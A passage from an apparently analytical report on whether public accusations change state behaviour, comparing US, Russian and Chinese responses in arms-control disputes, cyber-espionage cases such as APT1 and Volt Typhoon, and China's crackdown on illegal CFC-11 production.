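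The treaty capped each side at 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. *Evaluating Current Arms-control Proposals* (Woolf, Sokov and Dai, 2024) lists exactly 800 for the United States in September 2022, so adding the 97 converted ones in dispute would have put it well over the limit. Yet Russia agreed in 2021 to extend the treaty for five years with the complaint unresolved. It evidently valued the limits more than it feared the converted weapons, at least until 2023, when it wanted reasons to suspend the treaty.

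Russia's complaint about missile defence launchers in Romania and Poland had no visible effect while the INF Treaty was in force. In January 2022, when Russian troops had massed around Ukraine, Washington offered to let Russia check that the two sites held no Tomahawk cruise missiles, in return for similar checks at two Russian missile bases. The treaty had ended more than two years earlier, and Russia invaded Ukraine that February. The threat of war explains this offer much better than embarrassment does. Both complaints were technical and came from a rival, so few other governments had a reason to take them up.

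### Landmines

Campaigners and friendly governments criticised the United States over anti-personnel mines. President Clinton called in 1994 for the eventual elimination of these mines, but refused to sign the Ottawa Convention in 1997, mainly because the army wanted mines to defend South Korea. He then promised to join by 2006 if the army found alternatives. President Bush dropped that aim in 2004. Obama restricted the use of mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014, Trump lifted the restriction in 2020, and Biden restored it in 2022. In November 2024 Biden nevertheless approved sending mines to Ukraine, and press reports in December 2025 described a Pentagon memo that reversed Biden's policy.

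American conduct changed less than American policy. The United States stopped exporting these mines in 1992 and producing them in 1997, and it has hardly used them since the 1991 Gulf War. The stigma may have contributed, but the army also had little need for mines in the wars it was fighting. The United States set aside its export ban when an ally needed them.

The reversals fit Brewster's argument about passing governments. Criticism seems to have influenced the administrations that already sympathised with it, and their successors could undo the result with a memo. The critics' position has also weakened because five European countries near Russia left the Ottawa Convention between December 2025 and February 2026, joining the United States outside it.

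### The threat to test again

On 30 October 2025, minutes before meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea, Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. TRT World's *Russia and China alarmed by US resumption of nuclear testing* notes that Putin had announced a test of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, the day before. The Poseidon test was not a nuclear explosion, so it was unclear what sort of test Trump wanted to match. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

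Other officials gave a different account in February 2026. DiNanno said that Trump had meant Russian and Chinese nuclear tests "in violation of their respective moratoria". *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) quotes this passage to argue for the order. Assistant Secretary Yeaw said the United States was ready to match such tests at low yields but ruled out a return to huge explosions in the atmosphere, according to *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026).

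Washington, like Beijing, was therefore answering criticism with a counter-accusation. Each government presented the other's alleged conduct as the real threat to the test ban. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, also said that "smearing other countries" damaged the United States' international standing, according to the Star Tribune.

In the same week as Trump's announcement, the United States cast the only vote against the UN General Assembly disarmament committee's regular resolution in support of the test ban. IPS's *US Stands Alone Defying UN Vote on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2025) reports 168 votes in favour and 3 abstentions. The United States had also voted no in 2020, while no country did in 2024, according to *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the committee.

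The United States did not change its vote, but its diplomats showed some concern about how the vote looked. Its *Explanation of vote* (2025) assured Australia that the vote did not weaken the alliance, and asked for such resolutions to come up every two or three years to avoid "the same contentious votes every year".

No nuclear explosion had followed by October 2026. The underground experiment of 30 September used only chemical explosives, according to the agency responsible for American warheads (NNSA, 2026). The government had not said clearly whether it would resume nuclear explosive testing, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. Officials also debated testing in 2020 to gain leverage over Russia and China, but did not test, according to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026).

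International disapproval may have contributed to this restraint, but there are other explanations. A fully instrumented test would take two or three years to prepare. Putin has said that Russia will test if the United States does, and the United States would gain least if everyone resumed testing, because it already has a large stock of test data. Washington may also find the threat of testing more useful than a test.

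### How the three powers voted

The cases so far involve different charges in different decades. Votes at the United Nations allow a more direct comparison because all three governments had to answer the same question on the same day.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry into laboratories in Ukraine, Security Council, November 2022 | 2 | 3 | 10 | Against | For | For |
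| End to destructive anti-satellite missile tests, General Assembly, December 2022 | 155 | 9 | 9 | For | Against | Against |
| No nuclear weapons in orbit, Security Council, April 2024 | 13 | 1 | 1 | For | Against (veto) | Abstained |
| No weapons of any kind in space, Security Council, May 2024 | 7 | 7 | 1 | Against | For | For |

A common reading of such votes is that China avoids standing alone while Russia accepts it, and the vote of April 2024 supports this. Earlier that year the United States had concluded that Russia was preparing to launch a nuclear-armed anti-satellite weapon, as Woolf and colleagues recount. The United States and Japan proposed a resolution reaffirming the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. Russia denied having such a plan and said the draft should cover all weapons in space. It then vetoed the text, although it would only have had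 to repeat an existing promise, and China abstained.

But China was not the accused, and it knew that Russia's veto would defeat the resolution, so it had nothing to lose by abstaining. It also voted for Russia's alternative in May, which Western members saw as an attempt to distract from the original charge.

The two votes of 2022 do not fit this reading well. Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites in November 2021, leaving about 1,500 trackable fragments. The United States promised the following April not to carry out such tests, and then asked the General Assembly to call on all states to do the same. China and Russia opposed the resolution, together with Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria. They objected that it did not restrict the weapons themselves and favored a country that had finished its own tests. Most developing states, whose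 appeal China had cited when it stopped nuclear testing in 1996, voted for it. Neither China nor Russia is known to have destroyed another satellite since the vote, so a government may reject a rule in public and still follow it.

In the laboratory case, Russia accused the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukraine. The laboratories had received American money to monitor disease and secure dangerous germs, and the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that the UN knew of no weapons programme. Russia called a special meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention's members, which reached no agreement, and then asked the Council for an inquiry. Only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and all ten elected members abstained. The draft received two of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even without a veto.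 Russia, like the United States in the "yellow rain" case, lacked convincing evidence, and it persuaded even fewer governments.

China has also stood alone when an issue mattered enough to it. It cast lone vetoes against UN missions in Guatemala in 1997 and Macedonia in 1999, when both countries had diplomatic relations with Taiwan. From 2007 to 2024, it cast vetoes only jointly with Russia.

The record better supports a narrower reading, that China rarely leads the opposition to a large majority when Russia will do it. China does not always follow Russia when the cause is purely Russian, but it will join a very small minority to oppose an American proposal. Because Russia readily opposes such proposals too, China has seldom had to choose between giving way and being alone, as it did over testing in 1996. The United States also accepts isolation, as its vote on the test ban shows. In the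 AI negotiations, votes on autonomous weapons raise the same question of whether a country will accept isolation.

### Two warnings about Ukraine

Two American warnings seem natural to compare because the same administration issued both about the same war. In the winter of 2021–22, American officials published intelligence that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine with as many as 175,000 troops, exposed alleged plans to stage a pretext, and threatened severe sanctions. Russia denied that it intended to invade, then invaded on 24 February 2022.

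In February 2023 Secretary of State Antony Blinken said publicly that China was considering sending weapons to Russia, and warned of serious consequences. China denied it and pointed to American arms deliveries to Ukraine. In April its foreign minister, Qin Gang, said China would not arm either side. American officials reported no large shipments of finished weapons in the months that followed. But Chinese companies sold Russia machine tools, electronics and drone parts that its arms industry needed. In October 2024 the United States sanctioned two Chinese companies that it accused of helping to produce complete attack drones for Russia.

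Exposure may not explain why China held back when Russia did not. Putin had spent months preparing an invasion he considered vital, while China only had to refrain from something it had not yet begun. China was also exporting more than a trillion dollars' worth of goods a year to the United States and the European Union, and sanctions could have put much of that trade at risk. Because Washington has not published the intelligence behind the 2023 warning, it is also unclear whether Chinese leaders had ever decided to send weapons, and so whether there was anything to deter.

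China's actual sales are slightly more informative. China sold parts with civilian uses, which helped Russia while letting China say it was not supplying arms. A government worried about its image would do this, but so would one trying to stay just short of triggering sanctions. The warning to Russia was also meant to prepare allies and spoil any pretext for war. It did not prevent the invasion, but it was more successful in these other aims.

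### The cases side by side

The table sets the main cases together. "Material cost" includes threats and rewards that the accused state could lose.

| Accused and charge | Strength of evidence | Accuser | Material cost | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: nuclear testing, 1995–96 | Undisputed | Many states | Some Japanese aid | Defended the tests | Testing stopped, test ban signed |
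| China: missile sales to Pakistan, 1991–2000 | Disputed | United States | Sanctions | Denials, then promises | Several promises, further transfers |
| China: anti-satellite test, 2007 | Undisputed | Several states | None | Late confirmation | No similar debris since, programme continued |
| China: secret nuclear test, 2026 | Weak in public | United States | Threat of US tests | Denial, counter-accusation | Unresolved |
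| USSR: Krasnoyarsk radar, 1984–89 | Strong | United States | No START treaty | Denial, then admission | Radar given up |
| USSR and Russia: biological weapons, 1984–92 | Weak, then strong in private | United States, Britain | Aid, from 1992 | Denial, then admission | Military sites stayed closed |
| Russia: rocket engine technology, 1992–93 | Undisputed | United States | Sanctions, satellite launches | Bargaining | Technology withheld from India |
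| Russia: 9M729 missile, 2014–19 | Largely secret | United States, later NATO | Modest export limits | Denial | Missile kept, treaty ended |
| Russia: Salisbury poisoning, 2018 | Strong | Britain and over 20 states | Expulsions, sanctions | Denial | No admission |
| Russia: New START inspections, 2023 | Undisputed | United States | Loss of US data | Open suspension | Inspections never resumed |
| Russia: nuclear weapon for space, 2024 | Secret | United States | None specific | Denial, veto | Unresolved |
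| United States: chemical weapons deadline, 2012 | Undisputed | Iran, later Russia | None | Admission | Finished in 2023 |
| United States: converted launchers, 2018–23 | Technical, disputed | Russia | Part of Russia's case for suspension | Denial | No known change |
| United States: missile defence launchers, to 2019 | Technical, disputed | Russia | None specific | Denial | Offer of checks in 2022 |
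| United States: landmines, since 1997 | Undisputed, no treaty breach | Campaigners, allies | None | Repeated policy changes | Little use, but exports to Ukraine |
| United States: laboratories in Ukraine, 2022 | Weak | Russia | None | Denial | Inquiry rejected |
| United States: plans to test, 2025–26 | Announced by Trump | Most states | Threat of Russian tests | Counter-accusation | No explosive test by October 2026 |

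Undisputed facts seem to matter in all three countries. Conduct changed most clearly where the accused government could no longer dispute what it had done, as with the Chinese tests, the Soviet radar and the American stockpile. But undisputed facts did not guarantee a change, as Russia's open refusal of inspections shows. When the evidence was secret or the public evidence was weak, all three governments denied the charge and usually faced few consequences for doing so.

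This selection of cases could easily mislead. Much of the evidence comes from American archives, officials and journalists, so the charges that Washington considered important are the best documented. The American cases are mainly a missed deadline, technical disputes and openly announced policies. This may mean that the United States cheats less on arms control, or that its rivals are worse at finding and proving what it hides.

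Timing also distorts the comparison between China and Russia. The two look much alike in the cases from 1989 to 2000, and neither made a clear concession in the cases since 2014. The stakes differ so much between cases that counting the successes and failures for each country would be meaningless.

### Three-way nuclear talks

Trump has wanted China to join American and Russian arms control since his first term. In September 2020, according to Kommersant, the United States pushed for three-way talks, China preferred to include Britain and France, and Russia thought only bilateral talks with the United States were realistic. In September 2023, Russia rejected American proposals because of American support for Ukraine. American and Chinese officials held consultations that November, but China later suspended them over American arms sales to Taiwan.

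The end of New START in February 2026 revived the idea. That month, Shen Jian said China would not join negotiations with Washington and Moscow "at this stage". Reuters' *Official* (2026) reports that American officials met a Russian delegation in Geneva on 23 February and were due to meet a Chinese one the next day. Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) reports that by October the administration was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites.

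In October 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee had already passed a Japanese resolution that called, for the first time, for negotiations among the three countries with the largest arsenals. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2025) reports a vote of 145 to 5, with 28 abstentions. China and Russia voted against it. The United States wanted such talks but abstained because of other passages, including some on gender and development. The large majority did not sway China, but China had also opposed earlier versions of the resolution, so its vote was not simply a response to the new call for negotiations.

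Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their statement, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". It promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but set no date and did not mention limits on weapons. Putin acknowledged that the statement was unambitious and that nobody would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

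The statement also omitted Ukraine and nuclear testing, although nine months earlier Washington had accused both China and Russia of secret tests. In it, the three powers warned the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Putin, not to abuse its jurisdiction. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, said Putin had gained credibility and an "escape from pariah status". Russia gained recognition in Shenzhen as one of three leading powers without publicly correcting anything.

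China can refuse limits without looking irresponsible by arguing that the United States and Russia should make deep cuts first. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* gives estimates of more than 600 warheads for China and over 5,000 each for the other two. Xi also suggested regular high-level exchanges and a crisis channel among the three powers, and China has long asked the five recognised nuclear powers to promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Critics doubt that anyone could enforce such a promise.

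Modest steps look more likely. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the three countries warn one another before missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with the United States and China, and China voluntarily notified the United States of missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. A more ambitious idea is a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers per country, the same as in New START. China would give up little by agreeing, since it is unlikely to exceed that limit even if it fills every launcher it has. But without formal verification, the arrangement could be unstable.

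## What states did after being named: cyber intrusions and banned chemicals

Security companies record intrusions into computer networks, and atmospheric chemists measure gases banned by an environmental treaty. Both provide data on what states did before and after an accusation.

### The fall in Chinese commercial hacking

All the major powers spy, and no treaty forbids it. The United States objected specifically to Chinese military hackers stealing designs and business plans from American companies to help Chinese competitors. In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant traced thefts from 141 organisations to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Mandiant called the group APT1, from "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a well-resourced group that can stay inside a network for months. China's foreign ministry called the accusation unfounded and irresponsible. A few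 months later Edward Snowden, a former contractor for US intelligence, leaked documents about American hacking, which China could use to accuse the United States in turn.

The United States then turned to penalties. In May 2014 prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking American companies. In April 2015 President Obama authorised sanctions on foreign hackers, and by late August newspapers were reporting that his officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. On 16 September he called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Xi was due in Washington the following week and had already sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate. On 25 September the two presidents agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage,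 or knowingly support such theft. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage.

The most detailed count of what followed is FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, a security company that had bought Mandiant, reviewed 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. It found 262 successful intrusions by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them into American networks. It published the monthly figures only as a chart, which shows active intrusions falling from mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* reports a fall of 90 percent over two years, with the steepest drop in the summer of 2015. Softpedia's *Chinese cyber-espionage operations at an all-time low* (2016) gives a figure of about ten intrusions a month after the agreement, based on the chart.

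| Period | Pressure on China | Intrusions observed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2013 to spring 2014 | Mandiant's report, then charges against five officers | No sustained fall |
| Mid-2014 to spring 2015 | Charges against a Chinese businessman, then the sanctions order | Sustained fall begins |
| Summer 2015 | Reports of planned sanctions, with Xi's visit approaching | Steepest fall |
| After September 2015 | Agreement in force | About ten a month, then fewer |

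The intrusions continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into company networks in the United States, Europe or Japan. In one case, the hackers collected files on navigation software from an American technology company. Such files could help an army as well as a business, and outsiders cannot see who ends up using them, so it is hard to prove a breach of an agreement that forbids theft only for commercial advantage.

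### Why the intrusions fell

The fall began more than a year before the agreement, and also before the threat of sanctions, so neither can have started it. The timing of the threat does fit the steep drop in the summer of 2015. FireEye suspects that the hackers may have held back then to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit. China had likewise given up its nuclear projects in Iran in 1997 as a summit approached.

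The criminal charges came at about the time the decline began. They did almost no direct material harm, since the five officers were unlikely to face an American court, but they were embarrassing and may have led Beijing to expect harsher measures. Kevin Mandia, the founder of Mandiant and by then chief executive of FireEye, told Reuters that embarrassment over his company's 2013 report and the charges had contributed to the decline. He had a commercial interest in saying so, and the overall decline began more than a year after the report.

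Xi was also bringing the hackers under tighter control. *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (Sanger, 2016) reports that American intelligence officials largely shared FireEye's view that this partly explained the fall in intrusions. In February 2014 Xi took charge of a new leading group on internet security, and his anti-corruption campaign targeted officials and officers who used state resources for their own purposes. The largest reform moved the army's cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force, but it came on 31 December 2015, too late to explain most of the fall. Foreign exposure may also have helped Xi discipline units he already wanted to control.

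The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that the groups got better at hiding. FireEye could see only part of the activity, mainly on its customers' networks. The blog emptywheel pointed out that the latest figures might rise as more companies discovered old intrusions. Such late discoveries affect the 2016 figures more than the 2014 ones, so they probably exaggerate the size of the fall more than they distort its starting date. FireEye found no coordinated change in tactics, which would be surprising if dozens of groups had all learned to hide at once. However, one group replaced its tools after a report exposed them, and another apparently stopped attacking American organisations but broke into others in Taiwan, India and Japan.

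Most likely, the charges and Xi's reforms started the decline and the threat of sanctions made it steeper. China also promised Britain in October 2015, and the rest of the G20 in November, not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. Those governments had not threatened sanctions, so China apparently saw some advantage in publicly supporting the rule. But China gave up little by repeating a promise it had already made.

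### From company secrets to telephone networks and power grids

The improvement did not last. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two alleged members of APT10, a group linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with a long hacking campaign against companies and government agencies. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said that "China may not intend to live up to its promises", the South China Morning Post reported. By then the United States had imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, partly over technology theft, so China had less of a relationship to protect by keeping its word. Chinese officials had treated some of their earlier missile promises in the same way.

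In July 2021 the United States, Britain and other allies accused the ministry's hackers of exploiting flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email system. The European Union and NATO issued milder statements. The United States charged four Chinese citizens over other intrusions, but none of these governments imposed sanctions on China over Exchange. The episode is therefore a fairly good test of how China responds when many governments condemn it but impose few material penalties. China denied the charge and called the United States the world's leading source of cyber attacks. China's hackers were then in the early stages of two much larger campaigns, and the criticism did not visibly restrain either.

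A group that security researchers call Salt Typhoon ran one of these campaigns, breaking into telephone companies and other networks to collect communications. American agencies announced the campaign in November 2024 and published a detailed warning with 12 partner countries on 27 August 2025, according to Perkins Coie's *Salt Typhoon Cyberattacks* (2025). IDM's *China Infiltrates Global Telecommunications Systems* reports that the hackers had been active since at least 2021 and had reached networks in more than 80 countries. In December 2025, investigators found that intruders had compromised email accounts of congressional committee staff, according to ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system*, which relays a report attributing the intrusion to Salt Typhoon. However, the 2015 agreement allowed this kind of political espionage, and the United States does it too.

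The second group, Volt Typhoon, has entered the networks of American utilities, ports and other infrastructure, apparently to disrupt them in a crisis. The United States and its closest intelligence partners named the group in May 2023, and that December the FBI cut it off from hundreds of hijacked routers that it used to disguise its traffic. The group had already begun to build a replacement. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (2026) reports that the group sends its most sensitive traffic through short-lived chains of hacked devices, and that it used these chains more after the FBI's operation. The operators can rebuild a chain in less than two minutes, and a session lasts about four hours on average, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026). The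 lead researcher warned that his team's observations did not capture all of the group's activity.

China may even want Washington to suspect it of the hacking. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December had made indirect remarks, which the Americans present took as linking the infrastructure intrusions to US support for Taiwan. If the Americans were right, China was hinting at the hacking in private to show resolve, while publicly denying it to protect its reputation for compliance.

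Sanctions have not clearly worked better than criticism. In January 2025 the United States sanctioned Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company it accused of supporting a third hacking group, Flax Typhoon. In October 2026 American and partner agencies were still warning that the company built hacking tools and broke into networks around the world, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*.

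### Three accusations against Russia

At a summit in September 2016, Obama first complained to Putin in private about interference in that year's American election. On 7 October his administration publicly accused senior Russian officials of authorising the theft and release of Democratic Party emails. After the election it expelled 35 Russian officials and imposed sanctions. In 2018 prosecutors charged employees of a Russian internet propaganda company and 12 officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Putin denied any state role, though he suggested patriotic Russian hackers might have acted on their own.

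Russia kept interfering, but by different methods. American intelligence agencies concluded that it tried to influence the 2020 election, although they did not see the persistent attempts to get into election infrastructure that they had seen in 2016. Before the 2024 election, American officials seized 32 internet domains that they linked to Russian propaganda and charged two employees of the state broadcaster RT with secretly funding an American media company. The accusations may have made hacking less attractive, but election offices had also improved their security, and in 2018 the American military had temporarily cut the Russian propaganda company off from the internet.

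The second accusation concerned NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukrainian accounting software in June 2017 and disabled computers around the world. The White House later estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. In February 2018 Britain, the United States and several other governments blamed the Russian military. The United States imposed sanctions the next month and charged six GRU officers in October 2020.

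Russia has not released anything as damaging worldwide since NotPetya. The accusations may not be the reason, because NotPetya also hit Russian companies, including the oil company Rosneft, which gave Moscow its own reasons to avoid another program that spread out of control. Sandworm, the GRU unit behind NotPetya, continued to attack Ukraine, including its power grid in 2022. An hour before the invasion that February, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on a commercial satellite network, which disrupted Ukrainian military communications and cut the remote connection to thousands of German wind turbines.

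SolarWinds, the third case, was mainly espionage. Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update to network management software made by the American company SolarWinds, and used it to enter nine federal agencies and about a hundred companies. On 15 April 2021 the United States formally blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats. Six weeks later Microsoft reported that the same group had sent malicious emails to about 3,000 accounts at more than 150 organisations. The group also broke into the email of Microsoft's own senior executives in late 2023.

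Russian cyber operations have continued into the later years of the war in Ukraine. In May 2025 the United States and ten other countries warned that the GRU was hacking companies that delivered aid to Ukraine. Poland blamed groups linked to Russian intelligence for December 2025 attacks on wind and solar farms and a heating plant. As in the 9M729 dispute, Russia had little to gain from restraint because it was already under sanctions.

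### What happens to a hacking group once it is exposed

These histories describe states as a whole. *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020), by a team of graduate students at Columbia SIPA, follows individual hacking groups instead. It compares the dates of public reports, leaks and criminal charges with the groups' later activity, and draws on interviews with specialists who track them. The table gives the results for six of the eight groups it describes.

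| Group | Country | Exposure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT1 | China | Company report in 2013, charges in 2014 | 153 days to return to normal activity, then disappearance after the charges |
| APT10 | China | Company report in 2017, charges in 2018 | Pause of 8–10 weeks, then disappearance after the charges |
| APT28 | Russia | Charges in 2018 | Pause of about three months |
| APT29 | Russia | Several reports from 2014 | No clear effect |
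| APT34 | Iran | Leak of its tools and members' identities | Pause of 8–10 weeks |
| Lazarus | North Korea | Charges in 2018 | Activity continued |

The students conclude that exposure usually disrupts a group in the short term, because it must replace the tools and servers that defenders can now recognise. They attribute the disappearance of both Chinese groups partly to Beijing's desire to save face and attract business. One specialist they interviewed thought Russia, by contrast, welcomes the publicity because it makes the country look powerful.

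This evidence for a national difference is thin. The students did not compare these groups with similar ones that nobody had exposed, and they note that the pauses might be ordinary gaps between campaigns. American prosecutors had charged members of both Chinese groups but none of APT29, so the type of accusation may explain why those groups behaved differently. Only APT28 allows a direct comparison between Russian and Chinese groups whose members faced criminal charges.

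A more basic problem is that "APT1" is a label for a pattern of people, tools and targets. If China moves the same people to another unit with new tools, APT1 disappears but the spying continues. The students think this probably happened with both Chinese groups. Many specialists believed that the Russian group APT29 had gone quiet after early 2017, until the security company ESET reported in October 2019 that it had been operating with new tools all along.

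The Internet Governance Project's *Are Indictments in Absentia an Effective Deterrent for Cyber Attacks* (2019) counts 34 cases in which American prosecutors charged foreign hackers outside American jurisdiction. Critics doubt that such charges deter anyone, because the accused rarely appear in court. Dark Reading's *Disclosure Does Little to Dissuade Cyber Spies* suggests that exposure has lost much of its early effect, because hackers now tend to switch to new servers and carry on. APT1 was at a disadvantage because it was the first group to receive such publicity.

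### What governments want from naming, and China's reply

Governments may name a hacker for reasons other than stopping the next intrusion. In *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2021), Florian Egloff and Max Smeets argue that a government should first decide what it wants to achieve, then weigh the quality and secrecy of its intelligence, the seriousness of the incident, the political situation and what it can do afterwards. They warn that more public attribution is not always better. A 2019 Carnegie Endowment review of 24 American criminal cases lists other aims of charging foreign hackers, including punishing them, separating states from the private hackers they use, supporting joint action with allies and building rules. The 2025 warning about Salt Typhoon also explained how to find and remove the intruders, so it could help readers even if China ignored it.

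Chinese experts tend to be suspicious of these aims. In *Managing U.S.–China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (2022), a joint study by the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, the Chinese contributors describe American attributions as politically motivated and damaging to trust. They would prefer the two governments to handle incidents privately. This would spare China embarrassment, but their objection also has some merit. A government that makes an accusation without publishing its evidence asks its rivals to trust its intelligence agencies, and Washington's silence about its own hacking makes its rules look selective.

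China has since begun making public accusations of its own, a practice it had criticised. In September 2022 a Chinese government computer centre and the security company Qihoo 360 accused the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American electronic spying agency, of hacking a university in Xi'an that does military research. In 2024 the same centre published three reports claiming that American agencies had invented the Volt Typhoon story. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three alleged NSA employees, accused them of attacking the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games and offered a reward for help in catching them. That October the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time.

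Like American accusations, these name suspects and come with technical reports and rewards. Snowden's documents showed that the United States spies on China, so some of the charges may well be true. But China has published less evidence that foreign researchers can check, and few governments have backed its claims. Chinese officials evidently believe that some audience will listen, perhaps their own public or non-aligned states. They can also cite these cases whenever Washington makes a new charge.

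Washington normally declines to discuss such allegations, and it has not visibly changed its spying on China in response. Criticism from allies had more effect. After Snowden's documents suggested that the NSA had monitored German Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, Obama announced in January 2014 that the United States would not monitor the leaders of close allies without a compelling national security reason, though outsiders cannot check whether it kept that promise. He offered nothing similar to China or Russia, which suggests that who complained mattered more than how strong the evidence was.

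### The return of a banned gas

CFC-11, once common in refrigerators and insulating foam, destroys the ozone that shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet radiation. Countries agreed under the Montreal Protocol to end its production by 2010. Scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and an international research network measure CFC-11 at 13 remote stations. After 2012, its concentration fell more slowly than before. In May 2018, the scientists announced that somebody was probably producing it again, most likely in eastern Asia.

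In July the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, alleged that 18 Chinese companies were using CFC-11 to make foam, according to Hydrocarbons21's *EIA report challenges Montreal Protocol on CFC-11*. Stations in South Korea and Japan provided the physical evidence. Scientists measured the gas in polluted air reaching the stations and used wind records to work out where it came from. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the global increase to eastern China. Annual emissions there had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, or 40 to 60 percent of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

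China did not dispute that factories were breaking the rules. *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (UNEP, 2019), the country's own account, says that its environment ministry demolished two illegal plants in July 2018, one of them behind a seafood processing workshop. Inspectors destroyed a third plant in May 2019. Between August and October 2018 they visited 1,172 companies and fined six a total of 1.4 million yuan (about $200,000). The government also gave inspectors portable detectors and began monitoring factories that produce carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11.

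Emissions fell quickly. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) gives the following estimates, in thousands of tonnes a year:

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (world figure to 2017 or 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The fall in eastern China accounted for about 60 percent of the global fall, plus or minus 30 percentage points. The monitoring network has too many gaps for scientists to locate the rest.

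Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* reports that Stephen Montzka, the NOAA scientist who led the 2018 study, said "we raised a red flag" and that big changes had followed. But as with commercial hacking, the accusation may have strengthened a decline that was already under way when he announced the findings. Measurements of related gases suggest that production in eastern China fell during 2017 and 2018, when China was closing many small polluting factories for other reasons. Publicity probably still helped, given the raids and the sharp drop in global emissions in 2019.

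The conditions were unusually favourable. Laboratories in several countries measured the same gas in open air, which China could not prevent. The accusers were scientists and campaigners, so China did not have to give way to a rival government. The known culprits were small private factories, which the state could punish without admitting that it had broken the treaty itself. In the inequality used earlier, the chances of detection (d) and belief (q) were high, and the government's own gain from the violation (B) was close to zero because the factories' cheap foam was worth almost nothing to it.

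Money may also have influenced China. It received support from the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries meet the treaty's targets. Members asked for a review that could have led to financial penalties, according to Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production*. The case therefore does not isolate the effect of reputation, but China did correct a violation when outsiders could measure the result.

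Russia has also yielded under this treaty. In 1995 it told the other members that it could not stop producing CFCs by the 1996 deadline. They made foreign aid for the phase-out conditional on progress, and Russia closed its CFC plants by the end of 2000 with foreign funding. Russia was poor and seeking Western help when it admitted the problem, as it was when it gave up the rocket engine technology.

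Carbon tetrachloride has been harder to control, even though the Montreal Protocol bans most uses that release it into the air. *Continued Emissions of the Ozone-Depleting Substance Carbon Tetrachloride From Eastern Asia* reports that emissions from eastern China did not decline between 2009 and 2016. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* still puts them at about 7,600 tonnes a year, based on measurements. Factories may legally make the chemical as a raw material for other products, and some escapes, so detecting it in the air does not by itself prove that anyone broke the treaty.

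## Statistics and survey experiments on shaming and sanctions

China shut down illegal CFC-11 plants after foreign scientists and campaigners exposed them, but US accusations never stopped Chinese or Russian hacking for long. The difference may partly depend on who made the accusation. Political scientists have tested this idea with data on how governments criticise one another's human rights records and with experiments on how people respond to foreign criticism.

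### Criticism from friends and from rivals

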